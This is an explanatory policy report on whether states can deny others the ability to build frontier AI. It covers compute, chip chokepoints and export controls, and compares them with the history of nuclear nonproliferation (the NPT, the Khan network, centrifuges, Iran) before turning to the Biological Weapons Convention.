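# Can the ability to build frontier AI be denied? The record of past denial regimes

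## What it takes to build a frontier model, and what denial means

Technology denial is an attempt by a state or group of states to prevent others from acquiring a capability, either by withholding what they need to build it or by stopping their attempts. Governments have tried it with nuclear weapons since 1945, and later with biological weapons, fast computers and strong encryption. Their usual tool is the export control, a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used such controls to restrict China's purchases of the chips used to train advanced AI. Any of these regimes would struggle to stop an actor completely, so much of the argument concerns partial denial, which delays an actor, raises its costs or limits its scale.

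A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Whether anyone can deny others the ability to build one depends first on what building one requires.

### Training, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. Chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. A further stage, usually much cheaper, makes the model more useful for particular work such as programming. After that, anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference.

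Compute is the computing power that training and inference consume. Developers measure a training run by its number of operations, each a single addition or multiplication. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that no publicly known model had reached that figure by early 2024. The largest runs probably passed it in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so a single H100 would take some 1,600 years to perform 10^26. A hundred thousand of them would take about six days at peak speed, and more like a few weeks at the speeds developers get in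 practice.

Because chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The research organisation Epoch AI describes the method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit reflects only peak speed, so two fleets with the same H100e count can perform quite differently because of differences in memory and the links between chips.

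By this measure, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same source gives medians of 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's total had grown roughly seventeenfold in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold some 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Outside forecasts implied that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their compute again during 2026, which would put OpenAI near seven million now. There is enough supply for this, since Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed chips worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI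 companies*.

Only part of such a fleet trains models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival that manages to gather enough chips for one very large run would therefore still lack most of the compute the leader uses to find out which run is worth doing.

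### The inputs

Chips are one of seven things a developer needs, and the seven differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could withhold them.

| Input | How scarce | How visible | How copyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that make chips | One maker of the most advanced type | High: huge tools, few buyers | Very hard |
| AI chips | Few makers, demand above supply | High in bulk, low one at a time | Hard; substitutes exist but lag |
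| Electricity | Slow to add, but every large state has it | High | Ordinary engineering |
| Data | Mostly plentiful | Low | Easy |
| Algorithms | Best methods secret for a time | Low | Easy once known |
| Skilled people | Scarce at the top | Moderate | Slow to train, free to move |
| Money | Scarce at this scale | Moderate | Any rich backer will do |

The inputs with few suppliers are in the chip supply chain. Making an AI chip takes three steps, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS: design, fabrication and packaging. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design chips. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading ones, mainly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet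 lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Fabrication, memory and lithography machines are each a chokepoint, meaning an input that is necessary, hard to replace and controlled by few suppliers.

Epoch AI calculates that four American chip designers took more than 90 per cent by value of the world's advanced packaging capacity and fast memory in 2025, so a newcomer would find little left to buy even without any legal restriction. Chips also become outdated. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, so a stockpile would keep a denied actor at the frontier for a few years and then be useful mostly for lesser work. But the same progress also helps denied actors, because computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years and more and more buyers can therefore afford a fixed level of training.

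A chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew up to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has seven American sites with over 9 gigawatts planned in total, which Epoch AI compares to New York City's peak demand. Electricity is a poor chokepoint against a large state, which can build its own power stations, but loads this large are hard to hide, so they give outsiders a good way to see who is building what.

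Data and algorithms are much harder to deny than chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts them with hardware, which is detectable and countable, comes from few suppliers, and can be kept from others by its owner. A training method or dataset, like a finished model, can be passed on at almost no cost, and the first user still has it. Developers keep their best methods secret, and this may work for a while. But if a method leaks or a rival rediscovers it, the rival needs less compute, and the method can cross borders without going through customs.

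People who move take with them knowledge that secrecy is meant to protect. Much of the skill of running a large training effort is tacit: people learn it by doing or from experienced colleagues, and written instructions do not fully convey it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, a study of what smaller states can do about AI, argue that this mobility can make controls largely ineffective over time. They also cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017. A government can stop issuing visas, or make its own experts ask permission to leave, but it has no good way to take back what someone already knows.

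Developers still spend less on staff than on compute. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at about $6.8 billion of $9.7 billion in total spending for 2025. Two Chinese developers with published accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent between two and a half and four times as much on compute as on staff. Spending on compute is also growing very fast. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering lists commitments of $542 to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, by Epoch AI's figures, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Costs this high exclude most governments and nearly all companies, even if nobody tries to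 deny them the technology.

### Three aims, three targets

A government that talks of denying AI to an actor may mean stopping it from building a model, obtaining a finished one, or using one. The United States has tried all three. The chip controls of October 2022 were meant to prevent building. To restrict access to finished models, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

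Woodward and Rogoyski treat the June 2026 attempt to deny use as a turning point. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who say no government had previously enforced export controls against access to a running model.

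These aims call for different kinds of control. Building takes months or years and many chips, which leaves time to notice the effort and withhold the chips, but hospitals, banks and search engines use the same chips. A finished model is a file, and whoever steals its weights, or trains another model on its outputs, gains in days some or all of what took the developer years. Later enforcement cannot take that back. Some developers give the file away. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. If a model runs only on the provider's own machines, use is the easiest to cut off, because the provider can close an account in a minute.

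Chip controls also somewhat limit how widely a model can be used after it is built. Serving a model to millions of people takes a lot of hardware, and by 2024 most AI compute was going to inference. An actor with a copied model and few chips can run it, but not for many users or in many copies at once.

The problem depends on the target as much as on the aim. A rival great power has money, engineers, an intelligence service and the patience to build substitutes. China holds a small share of the world's compute, but Huawei designs AI chips and has them made through a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's. These made up roughly 6 per cent of the chips that the main designers shipped in 2025. Denying such a state the means to build can probably only delay it and limit the scale at which it builds.

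Building frontier models is already out of reach for smaller states. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They conclude that most governments can realistically hope to run models on their own hardware and govern their own data, but not to train models at the leaders' pace. A foreign power can therefore deny these states only access to frontier systems built elsewhere.

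A private company inside the denying state's borders is subject to that state's ordinary law, and it may also depend on a few suppliers for its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's supply. A criminal or terrorist group could not finance a frontier training run even if every chip were on open sale. Such a group matters because it might steal a model, download open weights, or pay for access under a false name, and controls on chip exports do little to prevent this.

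### Questions for the record

We can compare the historical cases by asking five questions about each: what the chokepoint was, whom the regime denied, how long it delayed them, what got through despite it, and what burdens it placed on those who ran it.

It can be hard to say whom a regime denied, because the people it affects are often not its targets. The June 2026 order cut off American users along with foreign ones. Leakage includes goods, documents, and engineers who change employer. Costs include lost sales and enforcement, and customers also start looking for another supplier, a slower cost that is easy to miss. This happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a combined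 cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars. The possibility of denial was enough to make Europe build its own system, even after decades of alliance with Washington.

Delay is the hardest of the five to establish, since it requires a guess about what would have happened without the regime. A country might have had good physicists, a research reactor and a hostile neighbour in 1970, and still have no nuclear weapon today. Foreign suppliers may have refused it the equipment, or its leaders may never have wanted a weapon, because of the expense or because they trusted an ally's promise of protection. The outcome is the same either way, but only the suppliers' refusal would be a success for supply-side measures, which withhold the means to build something. The ally's promise is a demand-side measure, which reduces the wish to build.

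Counting the countries without the bomb overstates the effect of export controls, because the total includes every state that never tried to build one. Counting the countries that got the bomb understates it, because a programme that succeeded after twenty years is recorded as a failure of denial even if it would have taken ten without the controls. Better evidence comes from the histories of particular programmes, which can show whether a government had paid for the work and placed orders abroad, which orders its suppliers refused, and what its engineers did next. With frontier AI, it is often easy to document that a developer wants to build a model, but harder to establish why it lags. A developer that trails the leaders may be short of chips because of export controls, or it may have less money or fewer experienced researchers.

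## Nuclear weapons: control of material and equipment since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of technology denial. Governments have had something definite to guard from the start, because a nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms split easily and release particles that split more atoms. This material can be either plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, or uranium enriched in its rare lighter form, uranium-235. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a bomb.

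Uranium from a mine contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors run on 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Uranium-235 is chemically the same as the rest of the uranium, so an enrichment plant has to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. In the 1940s that took an enormous factory. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes these figures from the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp.

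Assembling a bomb is much easier to hide than producing the nuclear material for it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that assembly can happen in small laboratories, while enriching uranium or separating plutonium needs large sites or gives off detectable emissions. Governments have also tried to keep bomb designs secret, but inspectors and export officials have concentrated on the material and the equipment that makes it.

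The first plan for controlling the material would have taken it out of national control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous enough to lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled afterwards. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further.

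Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, thinks Cold War tensions gave the American proposal little chance. His history of the period in the magazine Asterisk quotes Gromyko's later recollection that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and understood that Truman would not give up his. Baruch's plan did have one advantage over the treaty that governments eventually signed. It would have made any nationally owned enrichment plant illegal, whatever its owner intended. The treaty allows such plants, so outsiders have to work out what each one is for.

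The United States meanwhile relied on secrecy, and overestimated how long it would last. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon a few months after the report. Britain followed in 1952 and France in 1960.

### A treaty, inspectors and a list of goods

In the 1950s the United States also spread nuclear technology deliberately, sharing civilian reactors with friendly and neutral countries under its Atoms for Peace programme. Many of these countries began planning facilities that could also make bomb fuel. By 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states, and treaty negotiations began in Geneva. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of scholarly reviews, the political scientist Andrew Coe argues that the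 two superpowers "colluded" in building the nonproliferation regime.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those five promise not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other parties promise not to make or acquire one, and to accept inspection of their nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. The disarmament clause has no deadline, which has caused resentment ever since. The parties review the treaty about every five years, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document.

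The ban is narrow. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told the Senate that "manufacture" included building a prototype device, or parts that could only be for one. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* cites this testimony from an account by two of the treaty's negotiators. The ban does not cover enriching uranium or separating plutonium for a declared peaceful purpose. A government can therefore get most of the way to a weapon without violating the treaty, and Robichaud describes such states as very close to having a bomb.

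The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors then check the records against what they find on site, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. Their job is to notice missing material early enough for other governments to act; they have no power to stop anyone themselves. For the first two decades they mostly looked where a state had told them to. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agency learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme. It also found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access to more places. States choose whether to accept it, and by Robichaud's count it is in force in 140 of them.

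Exporters tightened their controls after May 1974, when India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, which they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection of them. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, known at first as the London Club, whose members agree on guidelines and write them into their own law. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added dual-use equipment and began to require inspection of all a customer's nuclear activities, not only the goods on sale. The guidelines are voluntary, and the group has relaxed them under political pressure. In 2008 it exempted India from the inspection rule at the urging of the United States, although India had kept its weapons and still hadn't joined the treaty.

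Both superpowers also tried to reduce their allies' demand for nuclear weapons. The United States repeated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the mid-1970s South Korea had a secret weapons programme and a contract to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. American officials told South Korea that the purchase endangered the alliance, and it cancelled the contract. This case is hard to classify as control of either supply or demand, because the United States kept the plant out of South Korea by using the country's dependence on American defence.

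### Fifteen to twenty-five states feared, nine today

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China), plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Kennedy's warning drew on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The study named eight states that might go nuclear by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its six. McNamara's larger mistake was to expect many more countries to follow as the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency made a similar forecast, naming ten more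 countries with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built one since.

Scholars who code national histories usually distinguish between exploring the option of a nuclear weapon, pursuing one and acquiring one. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counted some 31 countries that had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that had launched one and ten that had acquired weapons, including South Africa. Of the 21 that did not acquire weapons, 14 never launched a programme. The categories are rough. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery follows Bleek's earlier coding and places Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany at the exploring stage, but adds that Sweden had got much further than Japan. He says the five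 countries stopped there largely because they had no clear reason to go on.

Nuclear weapons projects have also become slower and less successful over time. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, an article that updates figures from Jacques Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, reports that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten launched since then succeeded, and Hymans has put the average for those three at about 17 years. One would expect the opposite trend, because technical knowledge and industrial skill spread widely in the same decades.

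Projects began to fail just as the treaty and the suppliers' lists arrived, which supports the case for export controls, but the kind of country that tried had also changed. The early projects included those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, all of which had strong scientific establishments. By the 1970s most rich countries either had the bomb or had accepted an ally's protection instead, and the newcomers included Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery cites research finding that non-military personal dictatorships seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly. Ten cases are too few to say with much confidence how far export controls caused those failures and how far mismanagement did.

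The demand-side explanation is clearly better for the industrial democracies. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge, and concludes that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building one. Refusing to sell equipment cannot explain restraint in a country that already has it. Scholars disagree about the reasons for this restraint. Some stress security and alliances, and others domestic politics or national identity. A 2016 memo for the Stanton Foundation notes that most of these accounts treat the treaty as marginal or irrelevant. Robichaud disagrees and gives considerable weight to a norm against acquiring the bomb, which the treaty and the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones helped establish. The zones let neighbours reassure one another, so that none had to arm for fear that another was secretly doing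 so.

Sanctions also affect demand, but looking only at the sanctions imposed understates this effect. Nicholas Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue weapons after Washington adopted sanctions policies in the late 1970s, but that the sanctions actually imposed were mostly ineffective. Governments deterred by the threat never start a programme, so they are never sanctioned. Those that are sanctioned have mostly already decided that a programme is worth being sanctioned for. According to Miller, the threat could also stop a programme already under way, provided that the state depended on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

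In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller argues that a civilian nuclear power programme gives a country skills and equipment that would help it build a bomb, but also draws foreign attention. The programme relies on imported fuel and parts that other countries can cut off, which gives the government one more reason not to cheat.

Supply still matters in this account, because fewer leaders will want a weapon that takes fifteen years, with a fair chance of exposure on the way, than one that takes three. Allison and Herzog cite work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, which similarly argues that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. If so, willingness should matter much more once a technology makes enrichment plants small and cheap, and such a technology already existed when Kennedy gave his warning.

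### How centrifuges weakened the chokepoint

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. One machine separates only a little, so a plant connects many of them. Such a plant uses a small fraction of the electricity required by the method used at Oak Ridge and fits in a much smaller building.

American officials saw the danger early. The National Security Archive's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* recounts that the United States ruled against Brazil's attempt to buy West German centrifuges in 1954, and agreed with its allies in 1960 to keep the technology secret. The US Atomic Energy Commission estimated how long different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant. It expected countries with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, to take about eight years, need help from a more advanced state and have trouble hiding the work. The commission's staff also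 recognised that classification could only slow the spread of the latest work, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

Secrecy also drove away one of the people who knew most about centrifuges. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on them as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and then at the University of Virginia. In 1960 his American hosts told him he could continue on a classified basis or leave. According to the Wilson Center, Zippe did not want to do secret weapons-related research, so he went back to Germany and joined a predecessor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations.

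Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this chokepoint has more or less gone. Kemp, a science adviser at the State Department before he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the centrifuge programmes of twenty countries along with declassified American and British government assessments. He concludes that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Small plants are also very hard to detect. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the article, Kemp dated the change to the 1970s and 1980s. He and his colleagues had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

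Thirteen of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help, according to Peter Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, which cites Kemp's article. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports a slightly different count of 14 countries that obtained centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had three to six researchers during its first three years. Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to make enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million at 2014 prices.

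Kemp concludes that governments should put less effort into controlling equipment and more into addressing the reasons states want weapons, such as insecurity and prestige. He would keep export controls for some purposes, because they make better, faster centrifuges harder to build and still restrict routes to a bomb that do not use centrifuges. They also hinder badly organised governments more than competent ones. In his view, Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, and being unable to buy what they couldn't make added to their difficulties.

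Kemp's history is good evidence that many states could develop centrifuges. Several of those that did, such as Italy, Sweden and Australia, had capable engineering industries and little need to hide, so their success is weaker evidence that a poor country could do the same in secret under sanctions. Most of the countries that built centrifuges never tried to make weapons material covertly, so the history offers little test of his claim about detection.

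Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, largely agrees with Kemp and thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty already supplies much of the political restraint Kemp calls for. By his count, only nine states are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, or were persuaded to, well short of a weapon. This omits North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Even including North Korea, very few of the treaty's 191 parties have cheated.

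### The Khan network and its customers

Montgomery disputes Kemp's account using the regime's best-known leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had access to Urenco's work in the Netherlands and took centrifuge drawings home after India's 1974 test. The National Security Archive notes that the allies' 1960 secrecy agreement did not stop him. He built Pakistan's enrichment programme with parts bought abroad, then used his network of suppliers to sell equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

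Montgomery argues that the Khan network slowed its customers down, although most accounts treat it as a disaster for denial. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. His plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and the people who could have explained the choices behind them had stayed in Europe. Pakistan dropped a plan for a simpler machine to follow the stolen plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simple machine themselves.

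Khan's customers had the same problems and were less able to solve them. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and know-how. Iran's engineers realized that the design was poor but did not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. Libya had money and had ordered complete sets of parts, but never got a working plant.

Buying abroad also made the buyers easier to detect. The customers all used similar parts, so an intelligence service that learned to recognise one customer's order could look for the same order from another. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it, the German-owned BBC China, stopped on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December, and what it handed over revealed much about Pakistan's and Iran's work. Montgomery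 doubts that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was ever fully committed to a bomb, and suggests he may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away.

North Korea did better, choosing a later and superior Pakistani centrifuge design and probably making the parts at home by 2009. It had first ordered metal tubes from abroad whose sizes showed what they were for. Montgomery thinks governments could have made better use of this warning. Khan's help did not bring forward North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium from a reactor. A 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen that reactor for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of power stations. The agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

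Montgomery calls the net effect of the centrifuge's spread a success for non-proliferation. That seems too strong, given that Pakistan has weapons made with the technology and North Korea has used it to enlarge its arsenal. His comparison of six years with two also supports Kemp's argument as much as it weakens it, since the quicker programmes bought little abroad. Both accounts fit a narrower conclusion, that export controls and intelligence work well against a state that tries to buy what it needs for a bomb, and poorly against one that is willing to build simple centrifuges at home. This does not explain why so few determined proliferators have built their own. Montgomery's answer is that governments in a hurry, with little faith in their own engineers, are drawn to buying as a shortcut.

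Allison and Herzog worry that this weakness may not last. They describe a race between technologies that help a state hide a programme and technologies that help others find one, and measure the balance with a simple index, the ability to evade minus the ability to detect. They set the starting values at 20 and 50 to represent what they take to be the consensus view, so the index begins at minus 30, in favour of the detectors. They offer the model as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a forecast. The balance shifts because detection has tended to improve in jumps after a scandal, such as Iraq in 1991 or the exposure of Khan, while commercial technology improves all the time. They also expect AI models to supply some of the practical expertise that Khan's customers lacked. Montgomery expects new tools to meet the same obstacles as old ones, and to help inspectors too. Even a small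 centrifuge plant gives off heat, which probably led analysts to a covert North Korean site at Kangson.

### Using force

Governments have also attacked programmes they could not stop by other means. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. This removed Iraq's most visible route to plutonium, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid also turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret one, and Iraq put far more people and money into enriching uranium.

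Iraq got much of what it needed from Western companies. In 1987 it acquired part of a German firm, H+H Metalform, which supplied its missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment, components and advice. Germany had an export law throughout, but a German court did not convict senior managers at the firm of breaking it until 1994, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. By then Iraq had lost the 1991 war, which interrupted the work, and United Nations inspectors were dismantling what was left.

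Israel struck again in 2007, at a reactor in Syria built with North Korean help. Syria never rebuilt it, and civil war broke out four years later. Both targets were reactors, which are large and easy to hit, and neither had started operating. Centrifuges are harder for an attacker to deal with, because a state that has learned to make them can make more and install them elsewhere.

Iran has been the main test of these controls. It bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in the late 1980s and hid the work until 2002, when an exile group revealed a plant under construction at Natanz. In 2010 security researchers identified Stuxnet, malicious software that had infected the plant's control systems and broken centrifuges. Press reports have traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Montgomery notes that knowledge of Khan's designs helped the saboteurs.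 Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to two years, and Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in the meantime.

A negotiated limit held Iran back further while it lasted. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014. Under a 2015 agreement, it cut the number to about 6,000, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran then began to exceed its limits, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

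Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

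The campaign removed most of the known equipment, but outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of the material. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the bombing started. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the size, composition or location of the stock. Iran also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. According to a confidential IAEA report of November 2026, described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear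 material.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end the war, which calls on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and waives American sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The two governments were still negotiating in November (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). That month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling the inspectors. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military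 threats*, 2026).

Almost four decades after its first purchases from Khan, Iran is not known to have built a weapon. Export controls, sabotage, sanctions and bombing all slowed its progress. Its leaders also held back for long periods. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped working on weapon design in 2003, though it continued to enrich uranium. Nobody can say exactly how much of the delay came from foreign action and how much from Iran's own restraint. The June memorandum leaves a more immediate problem, because inspectors cannot confirm that Iran has diluted its stock until they know how much of it survived and where it is.

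## Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins prepared to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. They are much harder to keep count of than enriched uranium. Inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium, but they know roughly how much there was and could measure it if they found it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons completely, but its parties have never created an inspectorate to check compliance.

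### What the treaty forbids, and why nobody inspects

The treaty took effect in 1975 and was the first to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. Parties also promise not to make weapons to deliver them or help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers use in war. The 1972 treaty doesn't ban research as such, so it did not settle whether scientists should publish their experiments on H5N1 bird flu in 2012. Nearly 190 states have joined. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) recorded that Israel has neither signed nor joined.

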